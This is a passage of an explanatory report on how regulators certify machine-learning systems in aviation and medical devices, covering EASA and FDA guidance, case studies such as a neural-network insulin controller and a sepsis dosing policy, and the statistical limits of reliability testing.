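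EASA sets out the objectives for each step in a concept paper, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main ones. For data, developers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labeled, and check that the datasets meet those definitions and suit the operational design domain. They must also document the path from raw data to the final model, so that an auditor who finds a fault can look for its source. Completeness is easiest to check when the domain is a set of numerical ranges. A reviewer can see that a dataset for collision avoidance contains no fast overtaking aircraft, but it is much harder to say what a complete set of images of "normal lighting" would contain.

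EASA wants a quantified bound on generalization, meaning a limit, stated with a level of confidence, on how much worse the model can perform on new inputs than on those used to develop it. Such bounds normally assume that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they give little assurance if traffic patterns or sensors change. Robustness covers small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and abnormal situations. For requirements-based verification, developers choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions.

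The concept paper also calls for explanations of the model's behavior for engineers and certifiers as well as pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully understand the model's internal logic.

It is unclear whether developers can meet all of these objectives. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that some can be verified only by experiment and others not at all. EASA has managed a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for generalization, data completeness and robustness. For networks that imitate a finite table, Christensen and colleagues propose meeting some of the objectives by storing a correction for every known error.

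For now, EASA accepts only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. It also excludes software at levels A and B. This probably rules out a network that chooses collision avoidance advisories on an airliner, since a wrong advisory could steer the aircraft into another. For small drones, however, the FAA's roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate even where a failure could lead to loss of control.

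### From the trained model to the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, and the aircraft runs it on smaller ones with different software. Test results for the trained model apply to the aircraft only if the deployed program behaves almost identically. Small differences are hard to avoid. Computers round numbers after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Some processors also multiply and add with a single rounding, while others round twice. Engineers may also store numbers in fewer bits to save memory.

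Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to show that such differences do no harm. Let f(x) be the right answer for input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the deployed program's answer. Then

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

The deployed program's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between their outputs. Suppose a network suggests cruising altitudes and is allowed an error of at most 100 feet. If the trained model's largest error on the test data is 92 feet, the deployed program may differ from it by up to 8 feet. If the trained model's largest error is already 100 feet, the deployed program must reproduce its outputs exactly. The designers therefore have to leave some margin for the engineers who implement the model. Valot and colleagues derive similar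 margins for other measures, such as average error.

The choice between actions needs more care, because a tiny change in the scores can reverse it. If two advisories score 0.812 and 0.811, shifting each by just over 0.0005 in opposite directions is enough. For such models, the researchers calculate the lowest accuracy that any permitted shift in the scores could cause and require it to meet the target.

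A precise description of the model connects the trained version to the deployed one. The simplest description gives only the mathematics. More detailed ones also specify the number format, then the order of operations, and finally how the hardware carries them out, at which point the two versions should agree to the last bit. Each added level of detail takes more work but allows a closer match. In several industrial examples, the deployed models kept the properties that the researchers had verified in the trained ones, even at reduced precision.

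The calculation uses a set of test inputs, so it does not automatically cover inputs outside that set. It also does not test whether the trained model was right. An exact copy of a collision avoidance network would repeat all of that network's disagreements with the reference table.

### A runway-sign reader at level D

Some networks can fit into DO-178C as it stands. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, a NASA-hosted case study by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. A network finds the signs in a camera image and classifies them as mandatory or informational, and ordinary text-recognition software reads the words.

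The researchers considered three uses for the same network. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure has little effect, so the system is level D. If it brakes the aircraft when the pilot ignores a "do not enter" warning, it could be level C. On an aircraft that taxis itself, it would be level A or B.

The developers found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated about 1,000 with a flight simulator, at four airports and in varied weather and light. They kept 500 of these, using 55 percent for training, 15 percent for tuning and 30 percent for testing. They also labeled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. To satisfy DO-178C, they treated the training images as part of the software's requirements. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each image tested, and reviewers checked that every requirement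 had a test.

At first, the network performed worse on the test images than on the tuning images. The researchers examined the failures and found that some conditions had too few training images and that some labels marked the sign's position inaccurately. They corrected the data and repeated the cycle until the network passed. It then scored above 99 percent on the simulated and real test images combined, against a requirement of 95 percent.

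That result is weaker evidence than it looks, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they describe the real-image test as a demonstration of the concept. If each of the 50 real images contained one sign, a network that found only 90 percent of signs would still have about a one-in-nine chance of reaching the 95 percent mark. The score, which the study calls precision, is the share of actual signs that the network found, so false detections do not lower it. The study tested for false detections separately, using images of text that was not on a sign.

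Level D made the exercise possible because its objectives cover only the high-level requirements. The developer must show that these requirements are sound and that the finished program meets them, including under abnormal conditions. Low-level requirements and structural coverage become problems only at level C and above. A level D assessor never has to look inside the program, so it does not matter that a network contains nothing readable. Since the network is the same in all three uses, certification at level D reflects that its errors have smaller consequences, not that its behavior is better understood.

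The study ran the network on a desktop computer and left integration with aircraft hardware to conventional methods. Work by Valot and colleagues suggests that this integration needs more attention for a network than for ordinary code. For level C and above, Dmitriev and colleagues were considering several substitutes for the missing evidence, including a backup system of different design, many simulated scenarios, coverage measures adapted to networks, and a check during operation for units whose outputs leave the range seen in testing.

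The FAA has taken a similar approach to a real product. Collins Aerospace, which employs Cofer, developed a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small network in place of a slower algorithm. The company chose a level D function for the trial. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network's design, operational design domain, data, training and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the two sides agreed on a method of compliance and that the FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper, its standard document for unusual certification questions. The network received no reduction in assurance for being only part of a larger system.

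### The rules in December 2026

European written policy is more developed, but EASA's specifications for learned systems are still a proposal. The learning assurance objectives are in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, dated March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and it describes itself as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, which plays much the same role as an FAA issue paper.

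EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal would turn the general framework into detailed specifications and, EASA says, respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on September 10 that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave its planned date as 2026, but it had not been published as of September.

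Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on June 3, 2026, extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement and to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards for its actions, and there may be no table of correct answers to test it against. EASA accepted comments on the proposal until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. European and American regulators could eventually accept it as they accept DO-178C. The committee's slides report about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft,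 with a new target of December 31. The first edition will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, at level C and below.

The FAA has not written separate regulations for learned systems and does not expect to need them for systems that do not change in service. Its existing rules require equipment to perform its intended function and require designers to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. But the roadmap says current software guidance is inadequate for showing that a learned system meets these requirements. The agency is therefore developing methods case by case, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm, and intends to adopt industry standards where suitable. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ended in 2024, also recommends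 new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### Process and product

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard, ED-324, emphasizes how developers build a model over how the deployed model performs. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed properties it wants applicants to measure. They include how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain, how large its errors are likely to be, and how much a small change in the input alters the result. Applicants would set a requirement for each property and show that the deployed system meets it. This approach is closer to medical device regulation, which relies more on evidence of the finished product's performance.

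The concern is reasonable. Suppose a team trains two networks, changing only the random starting weights between them. The development records would be nearly identical, but the networks would usually make different mistakes, and one might miss an advisory that the other gives. Anyone looking for these differences would have to run or analyze the networks, because the description of the process wouldn't show them.

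The committee replies that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behavior. It adds that the standard reduces the remaining risk by excluding models that learn in service and functions above level C. The runway-sign study supports the first claim, since the researchers improved the network by finding gaps and labeling errors in the data. However, they found those faults by investigating failed tests, so the process worked because it included evidence about the model's behavior.

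Whether test results can be trusted depends on the development process. A score of 99 percent means little if some of the test images were also in the training set. To rule that out, an auditor needs records of how the team divided the data. The auditor also uses records to confirm that the model on the aircraft is the one the team tested. The development record has no good substitute for these purposes, though it cannot show which situations the model gets wrong.

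The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because the draft standard also requires developers to verify the trained model against its requirements. In its slides, the committee calls the approach "performance-based" and treats safety in machine learning as meeting thresholds and accepting some error, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. The sign reader could miss one sign in twenty and still meet its requirement. A model can therefore satisfy every learning assurance objective and still break a rule that allows no exceptions, unless the developer has made perfect compliance a requirement and can verify it.

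## Evidence from clinical performance: medical device regulation

Medical device regulators already rely on the kind of evidence the FAA wants more of, the measured performance of the finished product. The maker of a diagnostic network has to show how well the network works for a stated purpose, on patients or on data from patients, but doesn't have to explain why any weight has its value. This suits learned models, but most of the resulting evidence describes averages over many patients, and an average can stay good while the device breaks a particular rule.

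### What a device regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) begins its review of a medical device with the intended use, which covers what the device is for, which patients it serves and who operates it. A network that points out suspicious areas to a radiologist has a different intended use from one that reads the scan without a radiologist, even if their weights are identical.

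As in avionics, the required evidence grows with the possible harm. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three classes of device, for low, moderate and high risk. Class III devices require premarket approval supported by clinical evidence. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and has put most of them in Class II.

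Manufacturers must also follow design controls, which require them to write down what the device has to do, verify that the design meets those requirements, and validate that the finished device meets its users' needs. For a network that doses insulin, verification could show that the pump computes the same doses as the trained model, but validation would have to show that those doses control patients' glucose.

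The international standard IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software. It puts software in class A if a failure cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. It requires developers to plan the work, write requirements and test the software against them, control versions, and deal with reported problems. Class C adds a detailed design for each software unit. The standard does not require MC/DC or any other fixed level of structural coverage, so a network's 100 percent coverage score matters less here than under DO-178C. But a network's detailed design describes only its arithmetic, so most of the evidence has to come from its performance.

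In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. If a device is right in a proportion p of n cases, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

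A device that finds 95 of 100 tumors has an estimated sensitivity of 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 91 to 99 percent. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 93.6 and 96.4 percent.

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of cases, not for unrepresentative cases, so the draft also asks for results by subgroup, such as age, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. Reviewers want to know whether the developers had access to the test data and whether those data are independent of the training data, for instance because they come from different hospitals. The draft gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. A network can learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer, and if the test photographs of melanoma also include rulers, its score will overstate how well it detects cancer.

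### Clearance by comparison

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification. The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, based on its intended use, technology and performance. US law calls the older device a "predicate", a term unrelated to the logical predicates in a traffic rule. A novel device of low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification and then serve as a predicate for later devices.

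A regulator can judge a new device by comparing it with an existing one, even when nobody could write a complete specification. No one can list the pixel patterns that make up a correct reading of a chest scan, but a manufacturer can measure whether a new device reads the same scans as well as an old one.

A chain of comparisons can also lower the standard gradually. If each new device is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 95 to 85 percent in five generations even though every device passed its comparison. Measuring each device against a fixed reference prevents this.

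### Changes after authorization

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change requires a new submission, which is awkward for a model that developers want to retrain every few months. In 2022, Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original application and may later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

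Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the data, the retraining method and the acceptance criteria. The third assesses the benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

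A hypothetical example in the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The authorized plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, for whom there had been too little data. In one scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model, tests it by the protocol's methods, and meets the preset criteria for patient outcomes and adverse events. It may release the update without a new submission, though it must document the change and update the labeling. In the other scenario, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answer) from the one in the protocol. The plan then no longer covers the update, and the manufacturer must make a new submission even if the retrained model is identical to the one in the first scenario.

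In another example, software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan permits retraining to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original catches 900 of 1,000 episodes and the margin is two percentage points. A retrained version that catches 890 could satisfy the plan, but it might miss 50 episodes that the original caught while catching 40 that the original missed. Comparison with the original device prevents a gradual decline over many updates, but it doesn't ensure that any particular patient gets the same alarm as before.

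### Drafts and priorities in late 2026

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers a device's whole life cycle, including risk management, data, validation and monitoring. The FDA placed the guidance on its lower-priority "B-list" for completion in fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that it was still a draft and that finishing it was now a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final guidance would only be a recommendation, and manufacturers could meet the law's requirements in other ways.

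As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. On August 18, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor such devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed scheme that places devices on two axes, based on how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the agency had received hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to draft guidance in fiscal 2027.

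### Advice that a clinician can check

The FDA does not review some clinical software, because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, lists four criteria that decision-support software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns. The other three require, roughly, that it display or analyze medical information, support a health professional's decision about care, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

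The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in early 2026. In *AI as health care*, Scott, Prebula and Kontos describe the update as relaxing oversight where clinicians can review the analysis themselves.

The last criterion is easier to meet with explicit logic. A program that applies a written sepsis protocol can display the patient's blood pressure, the threshold and the relevant line of the protocol, and a doctor can confirm in seconds that the advice follows from them. A learned policy can display its inputs and the score of each dose, but the doctor has no practical way to check why one dose scored higher than another. The developer could add an explanation, but its value depends on whether it reflects what the model computed. If the software qualifies for the exclusion, no FDA reviewer examines its performance, and the main safeguard is the doctor's check.

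### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices in these classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to assess products. Closed-loop treatment systems, which measure a patient and adjust the treatment themselves, are in class III. The FDA has put some insulin-dosing software in its Class II, so the same product can be in a higher class in Europe.

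The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must then manage the quality of its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. A system that keeps learning in use does not need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer defined and documented at the first one. The FDA's change control plans are similar.

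As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to both changes.

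### A network that copies an insulin algorithm

People with type 1 diabetes can use a system that reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. One algorithm for such systems, from the University of Virginia, uses model predictive control. A mathematical model of the patient predicts how glucose would respond to different doses, and the algorithm chooses the dose with the best predicted result. It follows equations that people wrote, though it contains more arithmetic than branches. The calculation requires a lot of computing power for a small pump, so Boris Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reproduce the doses, much as Julian and colleagues compressed the score tables of ACAS Xu.

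The researchers then compared the network with the original in a randomized crossover trial, in which every participant used both controllers in random order. This design compares each person's results on the two controllers, which removes much of the variation between patients. Swenson (2024), in *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas*, reports that 15 adults spent 20 hours on each controller at a hotel, following their daily routines as closely as possible. The registry entry, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists a planned 18 hours and describes the trial as open label, so participants and staff knew which controller was running.

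*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, reports that glucose was in the target range 86.1 percent of the time with the network and 87.5 percent with the original. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is dangerous if it lasts or falls further, and it was that low 1.9 percent of the time with the network and 1.8 percent with the original. Over 20 hours, the network therefore gave about 17 fewer minutes in range and one more minute of low glucose. It needed one-sixth as much computation as the original.

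Kovatchev told Consultant360, a medical news site, that the premise was that the network and the original controller would behave the same way, and that the results were identical. The averages are close, but 15 people are too few to show that the two perform equally well. Suppose the difference in time in range varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference would extend about 5.5 points either way, so the network could be anywhere from nearly 7 points worse than the original to 4 points better. Two runs of the same controller would also give different results, because people eat different meals and start from different glucose levels each time.

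Feeding identical inputs to both controllers outside a trial is an easier way to check whether the network gives the same doses. The group did this with a later network that needs 11 kilobytes of storage, down from about 3,500 for the previous version. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99 percent of the network's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and that none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

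This is much closer to evidence about a rule, since it concerns individual doses and specifically covers the situation where extra insulin is most dangerous. It still leaves gaps. A controller that gives a command every five minutes gives 288 a day, so the 1 percent with a larger deviation amounts to about three doses a day. Twelve deviations of 0.03 units in the same direction would add up to more than a third of a unit in an hour. The finding about low glucose covers only situations in the recorded data.

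Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, tested this network in six adults, who spent a week on it and a week on their usual care. Time in range was 66.4 percent with the network and 63.3 percent with usual care, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6 percent and 0.9 percent, respectively. Because the comparison was with commercial systems, it tests the whole new system and provides little evidence of how faithful the copy is. No serious adverse events occurred, but with only six participants, the true rate could be as high as 39 percent per person per week, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers call for larger trials.

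UVA has announced plans to deploy neural-network insulin systems over the next few years. According to the review of closed-loop insulin delivery, the near-term benefit will likely be greater efficiency, with model-based control remaining in place.

### A sepsis policy and four unsafe scenarios

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the customary treatment as close to a rule. Doctors set a target for average blood pressure, traditionally above 65 mmHg, give intravenous fluid until it stops helping, and then start vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Clinicians increasingly doubt that one target suits every patient and disagree about how to balance fluid and vasopressors.

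Researchers at Imperial College London trained a policy called the AI Clinician to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the training data came from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston hospitals. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and recommends doses for that state. Training rewarded the system when a patient was alive after 90 days and penalized it when the patient had died, but did not include a safety rule.

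Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked the AI Clinician's policy against such rules in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. No agreed standard existed, so they used expert opinion and published research to define four scenarios in which a dose was probably far too low or too high. They then counted how often the clinicians in the records and the AI Clinician, given the same data, made the unsafe choice. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid the patient has.

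| Situation (pressures in mmHg) | Unsafe choice | Times it arose | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/h or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Blood pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 L of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

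Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made at least one of these choices 21,489 times and the AI Clinician 20,079 times, or 6.6 percent fewer. The difference was statistically significant in every scenario except the third, which was rare. The test treats each decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so it probably overstates the certainty.

The researchers then added a penalty of 30 points to the reward for each unsafe choice and trained the policy again. The new version made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12 percent fewer than the clinicians. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians' decisions. Part of that fall was inevitable because the new reward included the penalties. The estimates also come from records of patients whom clinicians treated, so the study could not measure what would have happened to patients under the policy.

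The most important number for an auditor is 18,929. If the four scenarios are treated as rules, the retrained policy broke them thousands of times on its own training data. A penalty discourages an unsafe choice but doesn't forbid it, so the policy can still make that choice when the estimated survival benefit outweighs the penalty. The use of 750 states is another obstacle, because the policy recommends the same doses for every patient in a state. If one state contains patients with blood pressures of 53 and 57, the policy cannot follow a rule that changes at 55. A separate check on the exact blood pressure could block every unsafe choice in the table.

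Such a check might block good decisions too. Many of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices in the first scenario involved patients who were otherwise relatively well, and doctors may have deliberately tolerated their low blood pressure. The records probably include some dying patients whom doctors had stopped treating actively, although the researchers tried to exclude them. Some brain hemorrhage patients need an unusually high blood pressure. The scenarios, like the German rules on the solid white line, have exceptions that the formula leaves out. The data do not show how many breaches were justified.

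Festor and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept and say it needs more retrospective validation before it is trialled in practice. In a later experiment, researchers showed doctors its dose suggestions, with explanations, in 24 patient scenarios. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

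### How good averages hide broken rules

A rule might require an insulin controller to give no insulin while glucose is below 70 mg/dL. In a trial like Kovatchev's, with 15 people for 20 hours each, a controller that acts every five minutes gives 3,600 commands. If glucose is low 2 percent of the time, the rule applies to only 72 of them. A controller that broke the rule in one of every ten such cases would break it about seven times, and 99.8 percent of all its commands would still comply. If each breach prolonged the low glucose by 15 minutes, total time below range would rise by 0.6 percentage points, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

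The control loop also conceals dosing errors. After an excessive dose, glucose falls, the sensor registers the fall, and the controller gives less insulin for the next hour, so the patient may still end up in the target range. This correction makes the system safer, but it means that a normal glucose record doesn't show that every dose was right. The same excessive dose could do serious harm if the sensor failed or the patient exercised afterward.

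Average dose errors have a similar problem. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* compares a learned policy's daily doses with those of clinicians and reports a mean absolute error of 1.10 units (95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.12). The average would be the same if every dose were wrong by 1.1 units, or if nine doses out of ten were exactly right and the tenth were wrong by 11. The interval is narrow because the researchers had 42,037 data points, which let them estimate the average precisely but does not limit the error of any single dose.

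As with the traffic rules, an auditor needs counts of how often the rule applied and how often the device broke it. Festor and colleagues provide these counts for sepsis, though they have no evidence on outcomes. Such counts could go in the risk management file that the FDA's draft recommends for identifying hazards, calculating their risks and reducing any that are unacceptable. A manufacturer could list delivering insulin during low glucose as a hazard, add a hard limit to the pump's software, and test that limit directly.

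Complying with a dosing rule is not enough either, because the rule may be wrong. A policy that always aimed for a blood pressure of 65 mmHg would follow the traditional sepsis target but might still treat some patients badly, and only evidence about patients could show this.

### Avionics and devices compared

| | Avionics | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written requirements for the system and its software | Intended use, with performance criteria |
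| Unit of evidence | A requirement and the tests linked to it | A patient, an image or a reading |
| Tolerated error | Depends on the severity of a failure | Depends on the benefits and often on an existing device |
| Changes after approval | Developers assess the effects and repeat the affected verification | New submission for significant changes, unless an authorized plan covers them |
| Monitoring in use | Reports of failures and incidents | Reports of adverse events, sometimes with performance tracking |

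Specifications for avionics and medical devices differ partly because the tasks do. Engineers can say in advance how far apart two aircraft must stay, and a reference table can define the right advisory in every state. Medicine often lacks an agreed right answer, as in sepsis, so regulators judge the device by its results. The insulin network is unusual because it can be judged against both the original algorithm and patient outcomes. An avionics assessor would probably treat the algorithm as the specification and every significant difference in dose as an error to explain, while a device reviewer could accept the differences if patients did equally well.

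The two regimes also treat individual failures differently. A single failed test can show that an aircraft system violates a requirement, and the developer must then fix the fault or justify it. Clinical investigators expect some scans to be misread and report these errors as part of a percentage. An avionics file can therefore provide more evidence about a rare situation that engineers anticipated, while a clinical study can expose problems that nobody thought to write a requirement about.

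Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner system to be extremely improbable, on the order of once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C uses assurance levels and does not assign software a failure rate. Medical device regulators set no single numerical limit on failures. A cancer detector that misses 10 percent of tumors may be worth using if the alternative misses 15 percent. Comparing error rates this way is sound for detection, but it would not justify ignoring a limit on insulin that a simple check could enforce.

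Change control plans give devices more freedom to change after approval than the draft avionics standard gives learned models, because under that standard a retrained network would have to be verified again. With a change plan, the FDA makes part of its judgment earlier, by approving the test before the new model exists. If the test measures only sensitivity and false alarms, a retrained model can start breaking a dosing rule and still pass.

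Both regimes rely heavily on people to report problems. Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures, and aviation authorities can order operators to correct a defect. Device manufacturers must report adverse events, but a wrong dose that causes no visible harm may never produce a report. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, and Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor them. According to the Congressional Research Service, groups still disagree about whether the existing powers are adequate. To detect breaches of a dosing rule, any monitoring scheme would need each dose and the glucose reading that preceded it, because outcome statistics alone could miss the same breaches that the trials could.

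## Evidence from testing: samples, searches and coverage

Outcome statistics can hide rule violations, but a tester can look for them directly by running the policy in many situations and checking each action. This works for any policy, because the tester needs only its inputs and outputs. Testing random situations gives an estimate of how often the policy breaks the rule, while searching for difficult situations is better at finding individual violations.

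### The rule of three

Suppose that a policy breaks a rule in a proportion p of the situations where the rule applies. The chance that n independent trials all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the tester can ask how large p could be before this result had less than a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If a collision avoidance network handles 1,000 random encounters without a violation, the bound is 0.3 percent. That result is consistent with both a perfect network and one that fails once in 400 encounters.

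The approximation 3/n is good for more than about 30 trials. With fewer, the tester should solve the first equation exactly. For the six-person insulin trial, the exact solution gives the 39 percent bound, while 3/n would give 50 percent.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as one sex or age group. An auditor can likewise apply it to each kind of encounter. If only 60 of the 1,000 encounters involved a third aircraft, the bound for those encounters is 5 percent. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 1,600 trials to get back to 0.3 percent.

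### One failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The limit is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that meets it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

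In the same year, Butler and Finelli argued against relying on testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the same chance per hour. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies day and night would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. To distinguish it reliably from a system that fails ten times as often, they would need to see three failures, which would take 342 years on average.

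Butler and Finelli also examined one possible shortcut, which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, removing six faults cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs per second the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures.

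The other shortcut is to run several independently written programs and take a majority vote. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Neural networks trained on the same data may share mistakes for the same reason.

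Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000. It must run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of surviving another billion. A shorter test is enough only if the observer already had strong reasons to trust the system. A good development record is not a strong enough reason, because a method that has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts has, by a similar calculation, only an 11/12 chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

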